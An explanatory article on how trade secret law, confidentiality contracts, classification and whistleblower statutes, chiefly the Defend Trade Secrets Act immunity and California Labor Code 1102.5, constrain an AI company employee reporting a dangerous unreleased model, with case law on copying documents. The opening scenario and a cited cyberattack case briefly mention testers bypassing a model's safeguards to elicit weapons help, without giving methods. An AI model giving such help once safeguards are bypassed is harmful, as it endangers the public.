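# Trade secrets, confidentiality and security limits on AI safety disclosures

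## What AI developers keep secret and what a safety disclosure is

A safety disclosure is the sharing of non-public information about a danger with someone who may be able to act on it. In the AI industry, employees of the companies that build the largest models hold most of this information. Laws, contracts and caution limit whom they can tell.

Suppose an employee of a California AI company has an internal test report on an unreleased model. The report shows that once testers bypass the model's safeguards, it gives serious help to a person trying to build a weapon of mass destruction. It contains the testers' prompts, samples of the model's answers and a few pages on the method. Managers have read the report and plan to release the model anyway, but the employee thinks somebody else should know about the findings.

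Developers guard model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, and model architecture, its internal design, because a rival could use either. They also publish little about their training data, their defences against theft and the results of their own tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, drew on a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 32% for data sources, 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for effects after release. Those scores are two years old, and they measure what companies publish, not what the law lets them keep secret. An employee who wants to disclose a document must first work out which rules cover it.

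### Four restrictions on one document

Congress and the state legislatures write trade secret law, and the owner of a secret enforces it by suing. Under the federal definition, published on the US government site govinfo, nearly any technical or business information can qualify if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because the public does not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Reasonable measures ordinarily include limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016). A company that keeps its test reports on a restricted server with a warning on the cover has probably done enough. Whether the reports have the required value is more open to dispute. The pages describing the testing method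 probably qualify, because a competitor could use the method. But the bare finding that the model is dangerous may be worth hiding mainly because it would embarrass the company, and a court might not count that as independent economic value.

An employee who loses a trade secret suit may owe damages, and the code text on govinfo also allows exemplary damages (an extra sum meant to punish) and attorney fees. The employee could also be prosecuted. *Economic espionage*, the official text of the criminal provisions on govinfo, sets a maximum of ten years in prison for theft of trade secrets, rising to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million if the person intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit. For the ten-year offence, prosecutors must also prove that the person intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this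 would injure the owner. These conditions cover selling the test report to a rival, but they fit poorly if someone sends it to a public official to stop a release. The owner can waive the whole restriction by consenting, but a contractor who wrote and owns the test questions must consent as well.

Employers impose confidentiality agreements, usually in the hiring papers, and can draft them to cover company information that is not a trade secret. A worker who breaks one can be sued for breach of contract and may also put their shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that equity makes up a large part of pay at many leading AI companies, and that employees often can sell it only in sales the company controls. An employer can waive the agreement at any time, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it promised not to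 enforce the harshest terms of its exit contracts. A court may also refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. Neither possibility is much help to an employee who is still deciding whether to report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

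An employer cannot waive the government's limits on disclosure or control when they take effect, and breaking them can be a crime. Officials classify information by formally marking it as damaging to national security if released, and only people with clearance may receive it. Nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, which is secret from its creation whoever produces it, so a report on a model's help with a nuclear weapon could fall into that category before any official had seen it. Export controls limit the transfer of technology to foreigners, and the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office as a "deemed export". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the developer Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable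 5 models, then rescinded them at the end of the month. An executive order issued the same month directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, so a future test report could contain classified results alongside the company's own.

The last restriction comes from the danger of the content itself, and nobody imposes it. If the test report includes the prompts that worked and the answers they produced, publishing it gives readers the help that the employee wants to keep from them. Researchers call this an information hazard. It carries no legal penalty of its own, since the harm falls on strangers, and an employer's consent to publication doesn't make the text less dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues make a workable distinction. Developers can publish general details of a risk without undermining security, especially where other models have shown the same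 risk, while details of a concrete vulnerability should go first to people who can fix it.

### Protection from retaliation and immunity from suit

A company can hurt a worker who speaks out by dismissing or demoting her, or by suing her for revealing a secret or breaking a contract. Protection from retaliation addresses the first kind of harm. It typically lets the worker sue or complain to an agency afterwards and recover money or the lost job, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Immunity protects her from lawsuits and prosecution, because nobody can hold her liable for speaking out.

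An employee who reports a suspected violation of law may be protected from a lawsuit or from dismissal, but not necessarily both. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from liability under trade secret law for telling an official or a lawyer about the suspected violation in confidence, but it does not stop the company from firing her. A state whistleblower statute may entitle her to reinstatement but still allow the company to sue her over a document she took.

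For workers in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, the main protection is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. In FindLaw's text as of January 2025, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who gives information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and may not adopt a policy that prevents such reports. The section also protects employees who testify to a public body holding an inquiry or refuse to take part in an unlawful activity. An employee who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employer that retaliates owes her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, and a court may award attorney's fees. Under section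 1102.6, in an older print of the code on Justia, once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Under subdivision (g), however, Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". The California Public Utilities Commission, in *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, warns informants that state law does not protect a private-sector employee whose disclosure reveals a trade secret. The Institute for Law & AI rates the statute as quite strong, and it may well be for a worker who reports unpaid wages or dumped chemicals. An employee who discloses a technical test report has more reason to doubt its protection, because the company could argue that the report is a trade secret and the section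 does not apply. Describing the danger without the method would weaken that argument, but a less detailed account may also persuade fewer officials.

### Dangers that break no law

For AI, the word "violation" may cause more trouble than the trade secret exception, because releasing a model that gives serious help with a weapon may not violate any law. The Institute for Law & AI considers a nearly identical case involving a bioweapon and concludes that section 1102.5 would protect the tester only if the company had broken some law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues observe that even a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks, and the company adds safeguards that its staff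 consider easy to evade and misstates the results in public. Bullock and Arnold still find it highly uncertain that the company has acted illegally. After a disaster, a prosecutor might stretch some broad criminal law to cover the company's conduct, but that would not help the employee beforehand.

Under such a rule, a safety tester has to make a legal judgment. She knows how the model behaves, but lawyers would disagree about whether releasing it breaches a statute. The federal immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, so if no law seems to apply, she may lose both the protection and the immunity.

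The violation test still has some merit. It gives both sides a fixed standard and lets secrets leave the company only when officials have a violation of the law to investigate. A test based on danger requires judgement, and honest experts disagree about how much a model's help adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere. But Bullock and Arnold argue that the law lags too far behind new technology to serve as that standard. Their example is Napster, the music-sharing service that opened in 1999. Courts at first found some of its successors legal, and the Supreme Court reversed those decisions only in 2005.

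Some legislatures already protect employees who report a danger, even if it doesn't involve a violation of law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as another state that does not require a violation. California's SB 53, written for frontier AI developers, covers certain catastrophic risks. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has a similar danger standard, in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

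The bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. In the case of the test report, the company could add a weak filter to the model and claim to have responded.

### Who may be told

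The easiest person for an employee to tell is her manager. Doing so ordinarily breaches no confidence, and section 1102.5 covers the disclosure if the employee suspects a violation. The manager may be the person who approved the release, but the board of directors can overrule management. The company's lawyers represent the company, but the employee's own lawyer can advise her on which restrictions apply. The federal immunity also covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation.

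Outside the company, a regulator or law enforcement agency is the safest recipient, because section 1102.5 and the federal immunity both cover disclosures to it. Disclosures to legislators are less clearly protected. Section 1102.5 covers information given to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, so it may not cover a private letter to one senator. The pending federal bill would protect reports to any committee or member of Congress.

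An outside evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems with developers' permission, might understand the test report better than any official would. But an evaluator is not a colleague or a public authority, and neither section 1102.5 nor the federal immunity lists evaluators among the recipients. Gitau and colleagues find that the federal bill would protect a developer's employees and contractors but, on a plain reading, not researchers at a separate testing organisation, although they may see evidence that a developer has reported results selectively.

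An employee could also complain to a foreign authority. Bommasani and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to report breaches of the Act to a market surveillance authority, a public body that enforces product rules. An American employee who did this would be taking a risk, because the federal immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials but not foreign ones. The 15-year offence for secrets that benefit a foreign government could also, on its wording, apply to her.

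Disclosures to the press and the public have the least legal protection. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that even the federal bill would not protect disclosures of danger to the media or watchdog groups. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for going public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Classification further limits who can receive a disclosure, because board members, lawyers and reporters without clearance may not receive classified material.

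### Public safety and the protection of secrets

The case for protecting disclosure is that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the expertise to identify its risks, Bullock and Arnold argue. When they wrote in 2025, the United States required few other sources of information, such as audits and pre-release tests. Insiders matter even in closely regulated industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the reach of trade secrecy itself. She argues that private firms now do work that governments used to do, and that trade secret law shields them from the openness people expected of government.

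Companies have a serious objection to a statute that would protect every employee disclosure about frontier models, whoever received it. A rival could hire one engineer with access to the weights and let the engineer "disclose" them to the new employer. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours new whistleblower laws, also makes this argument. Developers would have less reason to pay for research that competitors could soon get by paying one salary, and criminals or foreign powers might learn from a protected publication how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

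That argument is strong against protecting disclosures no matter who receives them, but much weaker against protecting a confidential report to an official, who does not compete with the company. Bommasani and colleagues think that even sensitive commercial information can go to the government at little risk, provided that officials keep it secure. To help keep it secure, the Institute for Law & AI suggests a designated office or hotline run by an agency with experience of AI security information. It observes that companies would worry less if the law protected no other channel. That would be worse for employees, who would have no other protected place to report if the office did nothing.

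## The immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act

In 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act added an immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations to federal law, at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). The Act mainly helps trade secret owners, by letting them sue in federal court under federal law. Before then, federal law protected trade secrets only through criminal prosecution, and owners who wanted to sue had to rely on state law.

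### Where the immunity came from

Federal law already had a narrower exception. According to the amendment notes on govinfo, the criminal chapter on trade secrets did not prohibit reporting a suspected violation to a government body with lawful authority over it. This exception did little to help a worker whose employer sued under state law. James Pooley, a trade secret expert who testified to the Senate on the bill, commented in IPKat's *US trade secrets legislation on the way to full Senate consideration* (2016) that some courts had mentioned an implied public policy exception, but never in a way workers could rely on.

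Companies had begun to sue whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking non-disclosure agreements. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed a fix, which he summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016). The public policy exception might already protect whistleblowers, but it depended on the kind of information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the worker had obtained the material. A worker would have to pay a lawyer to guess how a judge would weigh these factors, and most workers did not know the exception existed.

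Menell proposed protecting disclosures to people who already have to keep secrets. Federal employees face penalties for releasing trade secrets without authority, and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. If a worker tells only them, the government learns of the suspected crime and the secret keeps its value because competitors don't hear it. He also wanted employers to include a notice of the exception in their confidentiality agreements, so that workers would know about it and take care with the secrets they reported.

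Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley put the immunity into an amendment. The National Whistleblower Center endorsed it in December 2015, according to the group's *"Defend Trade Secrets Act" Signed into Law* (2016). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 28 January 2016. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* (2026) gives the final votes as 87–0 in the Senate and 410–2 in the House, and President Obama signed the Act on 11 May. In Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016), even an active opponent of the Act called the whistleblower provision narrow but potentially useful.

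### What the words cover

The immunity covers any "individual", including an employee, a contractor, a former employee or a researcher at an outside evaluator. It probably doesn't cover organisations, because Congress set separate penalties for an "organization" elsewhere in the same chapter (govinfo), which suggests it would have named them here if it had meant to include them. If a researcher at METR gave a developer's secret to an official, the developer might have no trade secret claim against the researcher but could still try to bring one against METR.

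The individual cannot be "criminally or civilly liable under any Federal or State trade secret law". This rules out both prosecution and damages, and as a federal rule it overrides the state statutes under which owners often sue. The immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so an employer may still have several other claims.

The immunity covers only "disclosure", but misappropriation can also consist of acquiring a secret improperly or using it. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a federal case in Utah, the plaintiffs alleged that their opponents had given material to a lawyer and the Justice Department, and had also used it to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits. The court held that the immunity protected the disclosures but not the other uses.

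The worker must make the disclosure "in confidence", either to an attorney or, "directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official. Confidence depends on how she sends the material, so a letter to an official with a copy to a mailing list would not qualify. If she sends it privately and the official later leaks it, the natural reading is that she keeps her immunity. Congress also dropped the old condition that the government body have authority over the suspected violation, so she remains immune even if she tells an official at the wrong agency. That could help an AI employee a good deal, because it is often unclear which agency, if any, is responsible for a dangerous model.

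The employee must act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It is more sensible to apply "solely" to what the disclosure was for than to everything the employee felt or hoped for. A stricter reading would exclude anyone who also wanted a reward or disliked her manager. On the more sensible reading, an employee who sends a test report to a prosecutor to report fraud meets this requirement even if she is also angry about a missed promotion.

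The employee only has to suspect a violation, and it can be a violation of any law. Katyal regards this breadth as the provision's main virtue, since most whistleblower statutes cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. She suggests that the immunity would cover reports of breaches of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. This may be the employee's best argument for disclosing the test report on help with weapons. Releasing the model may be lawful, but if the company has told customers that the model's safeguards work while holding a report that they do not, the employee can reasonably suspect deception. If the company has said nothing misleading, the immunity does not help her report a release that is reckless but lawful.

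A person is also immune for disclosing a trade secret in a complaint or other document in "a lawsuit or other proceeding" if it is filed under seal, meaning that the public cannot read it. This part of the Act does not mention a suspected violation, so its wording could protect an employee who files the test report in a genuine lawsuit about something else, such as unpaid shares. She would still need a claim that a court would hear, and the report's secrecy would depend on the court's security.

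A separate paragraph covers workers who sue their employers for retaliating against them for reporting a suspected violation. Such a worker may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if she files any document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order. The paragraph does not create a right to sue for retaliation, so she has to find one in another statute.

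### Notice to workers and the penalty for omitting it

An employer must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, made or updated after 11 May 2016, that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants. Instead of including the notice, the contract can refer to a policy document that sets out how to report suspected violations of the law.

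An employer that does not give an employee notice of the immunity cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from that employee under the federal Act. In *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), a federal court in Michigan applied this penalty to companies that had given no notice, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*. The penalty is mild, because the employer can still sue and win ordinary damages or an injunction, and the confidentiality agreement remains in force. Nobody checks the contracts in advance, so a worker who never received the notice may first learn of the immunity from her defense lawyer.

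### Loftus, Lannett and Pircio

The first reported ruling on the immunity came seven months after the Act and involved Timothy Loftus, a director of disability insurance benefits at the insurer Unum. In September 2016 Unum's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation of claims practices. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2016) recounts that cameras then filmed him leaving the building with two boxes and a briefcase, and two days later with a shopping bag full of documents. He also took his laptop, which he later returned, but he kept the documents. His lawyer told Unum that they might be evidence in government inquiries into the company.

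Unum sued Loftus in Massachusetts for trade secret misappropriation and for conversion, the wrongful taking of another's property. Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims because he had given the documents to his lawyer to investigate a violation. The court refused in December 2016 because it could not tell from Unum's complaint which documents he had taken, whether he had given all of them to the lawyer or whether he planned to use them for anything else. It also granted Unum an injunction based only on the conversion claim, after Loftus conceded that this claim was at least arguable.

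In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Menell attacked the decision. The injunction required Loftus and his lawyer to give the documents to the court, destroy every copy and state under oath whether anyone else had received them. It also barred Loftus from giving them to third parties without the court's permission, and Menell took third parties to include the government. He thought this let Unum learn what investigators might know before they began investigating. Suits under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on the government, start under seal partly to prevent this.

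He is persuasive about the injunction but less so about the conversion claim. He argued that the conversion claim should have been dismissed along with the trade secret claims, because without them the federal court would have lost its basis for hearing the case. But a company whose conversion claim is dismissed for that reason can usually refile it in state court.

The employee did better in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). Wendy Christian sued the drug company Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after it fired her in January 2015. She gave her lawyers company documents she had kept, and she produced more than 22,000 pages in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Lannett countersued, saying the pages contained trade secrets. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the trade secret counterclaim under the immunity, which Seyfarth Shaw thought was the first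 such dismissal. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* points out that Christian was not exposing a fraud on the government, so a personal discrimination claim can count as a suspected violation of law.

*Lannett* is a weaker precedent than it looks because Christian's only relevant disclosure after the Act took effect was one the court had ordered in discovery. Her alleged disclosure to her husband in 2013 predated the Act, so the Act did not cover it. An employee of an AI company who takes a test report to a lawyer before any lawsuit is filed is closer to Loftus's position.

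*FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, comes closest to that employee's case. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy with its financial controls. Prosecutors had charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies alleged that after Clearsulting dismissed him, he took 57 files, some unrelated to his work.

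Judge J. Philip Calabrese dismissed the federal and state trade secret claims without discovery. The companies argued that Pircio might have had other purposes, but the judge called this speculation because they did not allege that he had shown the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. The judge added that impure motives would not have changed the result.

The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it improperly. The judge replied that exceeding one's permission to view files is not "improper means" as the Act defines it, and that it would be nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document but not for obtaining it. Employees may not be able to rely on that answer in other cases. The definition uses the word "includes" before listing theft and several other methods, so the list may not be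 exhaustive. The judge also noted that the complaint never used the word "theft", which a company could add to a future complaint.

Pircio's win was only partial, because the judge did not decide part of the contract claim, a claim under Ohio law, or Pircio's own claims for wrongful dismissal. The parties were free to take all of these to a state court.

Workers still have little case law to rely on. Owners have filed more than 9,500 cases under the Act in ten years, by Mondaq's count, but in 2021 Judge Calabrese found no earlier authority directly addressing how the immunity applies to misappropriation claims. Trial judges made the rulings described here, and no other court has to follow them.

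### Whether immunity can end a suit at the start

For a worker, the main difference between *Loftus* and *Pircio* is how much she may have to spend defending herself even if the immunity covers her. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers little beyond the complaint and the documents it relies on. An affirmative defence is a reason for avoiding liability that the defendant has to raise and prove. If the immunity is an affirmative defence, an employer can write a complaint about missing files without mentioning the worker's lawyer or her suspicions. The judge then cannot see why the worker took the files, and the worker has to go through discovery, which can mean months of legal fees.

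Menell argues that Congress meant to protect whistleblowers from having to defend a lawsuit. He compares the provision with the immunity of public officials, which the Supreme Court described in *Saucier v. Katz* (2001) as protection from being sued at all. Grassley had promised that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft", and allegations are made long before a judgment. Menell warns that under *Loftus* an owner can force any whistleblower to defend a lawsuit merely by questioning her motive. He proposes that the whistleblower swear that she disclosed the material only to a lawyer or an official, and only to report or investigate a violation. The owner would then need concrete evidence to the contrary to continue the suit.

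The wording of the statute gives reasonable support to the courts' position. Congress provided that an individual shall not be "held" liable, under a heading about immunity "from liability", and did not mention immunity from suit. Menell's rule might also neglect the employer's interests, because a worker who was selling secrets could swear the same oath, and the employer would have to disprove it before seeing her messages. Judge Calabrese agreed with the *Loftus* court that the immunity is an affirmative defence. He could apply it at once only because the companies had attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer, which followed the wording of the statute and confirmed who had received the files.

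IPWatchdog advises companies not to concede that the immunity applies and to sue first, because their complaint then determines which facts the judge may consider. It reviewed four rulings from 2016 to 2019. The only worker who established the immunity at the outset was Christian, who had sued first. In the other three cases, the company sued first and the court let its trade secret claims proceed.

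A judge could address much of Menell's concern without accepting his theory. Courts can decide a case on sworn statements and documents before trial, and a judge could limit the first round of discovery to what the worker took and who received it. If the worker gave the material only to one lawyer and one agency, the trade secret claim would end there. But the worker would still have paid for that round, and courts don't have to proceed this way.

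### The test report and six possible recipients

Suppose the employee with the report on help with weapons suspects that her company has deceived its customers about the model's safeguards. Whether the immunity covers her depends on whom she tells and how.

A **state attorney general** is a state official, and many such offices enforce laws against deceptive business practices. If she sends the report to the attorney general confidentially and names the suspected deception, she meets every condition for immunity. If she describes only a dangerous model that somebody ought to stop, the company could argue that she was not reporting a violation. The Act's wording does not limit her to sending the relevant pages, though Menell notes that some courts had imposed such a limit on whistleblowers before the Act. She may still want to leave out the working prompts, since the attorney general does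 not need them to investigate a misleading statement.

A **member of Congress** holds federal office and so should count as a federal official, although the subsection does not define the term. A staff member's status is less certain, but if the staffer receives the report on a senator's behalf, the employee can argue that she has told the senator "indirectly". The employee's purpose is a more serious problem, because people often go to Congress when the law is inadequate. If she sends the report to show that Congress should regulate such models, she is asking for a new law rather than reporting a violation of an existing one. She should also agree with the office beforehand on how it will keep the report confidential, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate.

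Her own lawyer is probably the safest person to tell first. The immunity covers disclosures made to investigate a suspected violation as well as to report one, so she can ask whether the company's conduct is illegal. If the lawyer concludes that it is legal, the immunity should still cover what she has already disclosed, because she suspected a violation at the time. The lawyer is also an "individual" under the statute and can pass the report to an official with the same immunity. But the lawyer may need a technical expert to understand the report. Katyal observes that the statute does not provide for experts, but thinks there are arguments for extending the immunity to them.

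An outside evaluator such as METR is not a listed recipient, but an employee who asks METR to pass her report to the government might argue that she is telling the government "indirectly". That argument could work if METR served only as a messenger, but it would be weak if she also wanted METR's opinion. No court in these cases has tested it. A government employee who tests models may well be an official, and therefore a listed recipient.

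The immunity does not cover disclosures to the **EU AI Office**, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, because it is a foreign authority. The words "violation of law" are not limited to American law, so she can argue that the immunity lets her ask a lawyer whether the company has broken the EU's AI Act. The immunity would not cover the lawyer then sending the report to the AI Office.

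The immunity does not cover disclosure to a reporter either, even if an employee has her lawyer send the document. Under the approach in *Sorensen*, giving the report to a newspaper should not remove her immunity for an earlier confidential disclosure to an official. But it would give the company evidence that she had other purposes, and Pircio won early partly because nobody alleged that he had told anyone else.

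### Claims the immunity leaves open

The most obvious gap is claims for breach of contract, because Congress granted immunity only under trade secret law. Menell had promised that his exception would assure workers that they did not break their non-disclosure agreements by consulting a lawyer about a confidential report. Judge Calabrese did bar Clearsulting from suing Pircio over protected disclosures, but he relied on Pircio's employment agreement, which incorporated section 1833(b). Other employers who give the required notice may also have incorporated the immunity into their contracts. If an employer has only referred to a policy document or has given no notice, a worker would need another argument, such as that courts should not enforce a contract that stops people from reporting crimes.

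**Property and copyright** claims also survive the immunity. In *Loftus*, Unum used a conversion claim to obtain an order for the documents while the trade secret dispute was still open. The company also normally owns the copyright in a test report, so copying one could bring an infringement claim. The employee could argue that copying it for an official was fair use, but section 1833(b) would not support that defense.

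Congress excluded unlawful **computer access** from the immunity. Under the last paragraph of the subsection, the immunity does not authorise or limit liability for acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Pircio escaped a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, only because the appeals court for Ohio reads that statute as covering hackers, not employees who misuse files they can open. Arent Fox's *2021 Trade Secrets Report* (2021) notes that the Supreme Court ruled on the statute's scope that year. The majority in that case, *Van Buren v. United States*, also read the statute narrowly, but left people liable for taking information from files or folders that are off limits to them. An AI company's employee who opens the report with her ordinary login is fairly safe from this claim, but not if she borrows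 a colleague's password to reach the restricted server. Katyal proposes adding a whistleblower exception to the hacking statute.

The same paragraph leaves **secrecy and export offences** untouched, so the immunity is no defence to a charge of passing on classified results.

The immunity also does not prevent **dismissal**. In the Government Accountability Project's *President Signs "Defend Trade Secrets Act"* (2016), the group's legal director, Tom Devine, called the provision a landmark because it protects whistleblowers "from any form of harassment", including lawsuits and prosecutions. He was right that earlier whistleblower laws had mostly dealt with punishment at work, and that this one stops a kind of lawsuit they did not. But an employee dismissed in California would have to sue under section 1102.5, and the company could invoke that section's trade secret exception. She could argue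 that the exception cannot cover a disclosure that federal law makes immune. That argument is sensible, but the federal provision does not settle it.

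## Employees who copied company documents and were sued

Whistleblowers who report a danger have often copied documents first. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not block contract, property or computer-access claims. Timothy Loftus's employer, for example, used a property claim to get its documents back. When employers sue over the copying itself, judges have had to decide how much a whistleblower may take, mostly without guidance from the Act.

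### Why whistleblowers copy files and why employers sue

A report without documents is easy to dismiss. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California quoted an article by Richard Moberly and colleagues, which noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received over 3,200 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2013, besides tens of thousands of other complaints and referrals. Documents help SEC staff check tips and decide which ones deserve attention. Copies also survive if the company destroys the originals. The court recalled that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded two tons of documents just before the SEC's investigation into Enron. Frances Haugen's account of Facebook would have been less persuasive without the internal documents she copied. Claims about an unreleased AI model are even harder to check, because the official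 who receives them probably cannot test the model himself.

Employers have reasons to object to copying even when the whistleblower is honest. The files may contain other people's private information, and a company that wants to keep its trade secrets has to make some effort to protect them. The court also cited a warning from a 1965 decision that employers who cannot rely on confidentiality will tell their staff less. At an AI company, that could mean fewer employees see safety test results, and so fewer could object.

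BofI Federal Bank, an internet bank in San Diego, sued its former auditor Matthew Erhart for breach of contract, conversion, disloyalty, negligence, fraud, unfair business practices and violations of two computer-access statutes. It did not sue him for trade secret misappropriation, although the judge thought some of the files, such as the bank's strategic plan, were probably trade secrets. An employer that leaves out a trade secret claim largely avoids the federal immunity.

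### How much the employee took and how relevant it was

Mary Cafasso worked for a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics. According to the National Law Review, after learning that her job would end, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, amounting to tens of thousands of pages, in anticipation of a suit under the False Claims Act, the statute on fraud against the government. She chose files by their names without opening any of them. The company counterclaimed for breach of her confidentiality agreement and won without a trial.

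The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result in 2011. The judges saw "some merit" in an exception to confidentiality agreements for whistleblowers, but they declined to decide whether one existed. They wrote that anyone relying on such an exception would have to justify why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim. Cafasso could not do that for files she had never read. The judges feared that an exception broad enough to cover her would make any confidentiality agreement unenforceable once the employee filed a fraud suit.

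Trial judges have disagreed about smaller collections. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a Virginia court enforced an agreement against an employee who claimed to be a whistleblower, and refused to let workers "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" just because the papers might help them. A California court took the opposite view in *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), where the whistleblowers had taken only documents relevant to the fraud they alleged. That selectivity makes the two decisions easier to reconcile than their language suggests, since the Virginia court was objecting to taking documents in bulk.

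An employee who takes only a few documents can still lose in court if they prove nothing. Kathleen Niswander, a claims adjuster who worked from home for the Cincinnati Insurance Company, had joined a class action over unequal pay for women. Her lawyers asked her for any documents that might help. She admitted she had none about pay, so she sent papers she thought were relevant to a different complaint, that her supervisor was retaliating against her for joining the suit. Some were emails about her performance. Others were claim files with policyholders' personal information, which contained no evidence of retaliation and only jogged her memory of it. The company fired her in December 2005 for breaking its privacy policy.

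In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Ohio, upheld the dismissal. To decide whether Niswander's delivery of the documents was reasonable, the court considered how she had obtained them, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating the policy. The court added that the case would have been different if the documents had reasonably supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed that they did.

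Niswander lost her job, but the trial court rejected the company's conversion claim against her, and she did not have to pay for the documents. Whether an employer may dismiss someone for copying documents is a separate question from whether it can collect damages, and most of the case law on reasonableness concerns dismissal.

### How the employee obtained the documents and who received them

Courts are most sympathetic to employees who come across a document while doing their jobs. In *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (1998), a manager found papers on his company-issued computer that seemed to show a plan to remove older executives. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and Monsanto fired him. The appeals court let his retaliation claim proceed because he had acquired the papers innocently and had not misused them afterwards.

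In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), by contrast, an employee who had just been passed over for promotion searched his supervisor's desk at night, copied a list ranking colleagues for layoff and showed it to one of them. The Ninth Circuit called this a serious breach of trust and held that age discrimination law did not protect it. He had no business searching the desk, and the colleague had no use for the list and could only be upset by it.

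Niswander's case fell between these. She already had the claim files at home for work, but the judges refused to call her acquisition innocent because she had searched the files for evidence. That seems harsh, since courts penalise employees who take documents indiscriminately, and an employee has to search to find the relevant ones. The search probably counted against her mainly because she found nothing relevant.

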